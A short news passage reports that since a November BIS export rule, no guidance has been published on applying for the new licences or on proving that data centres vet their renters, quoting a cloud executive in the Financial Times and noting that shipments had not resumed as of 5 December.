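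Since the November rule, BIS doesn't appear to have published instructions on how to apply for the new licences, or on what evidence it would accept that a data centre has checked its renters. A cloud company executive told the Financial Times, "No one knows how to apply for this licence". As of 5 December there were no reports that shipments had resumed.
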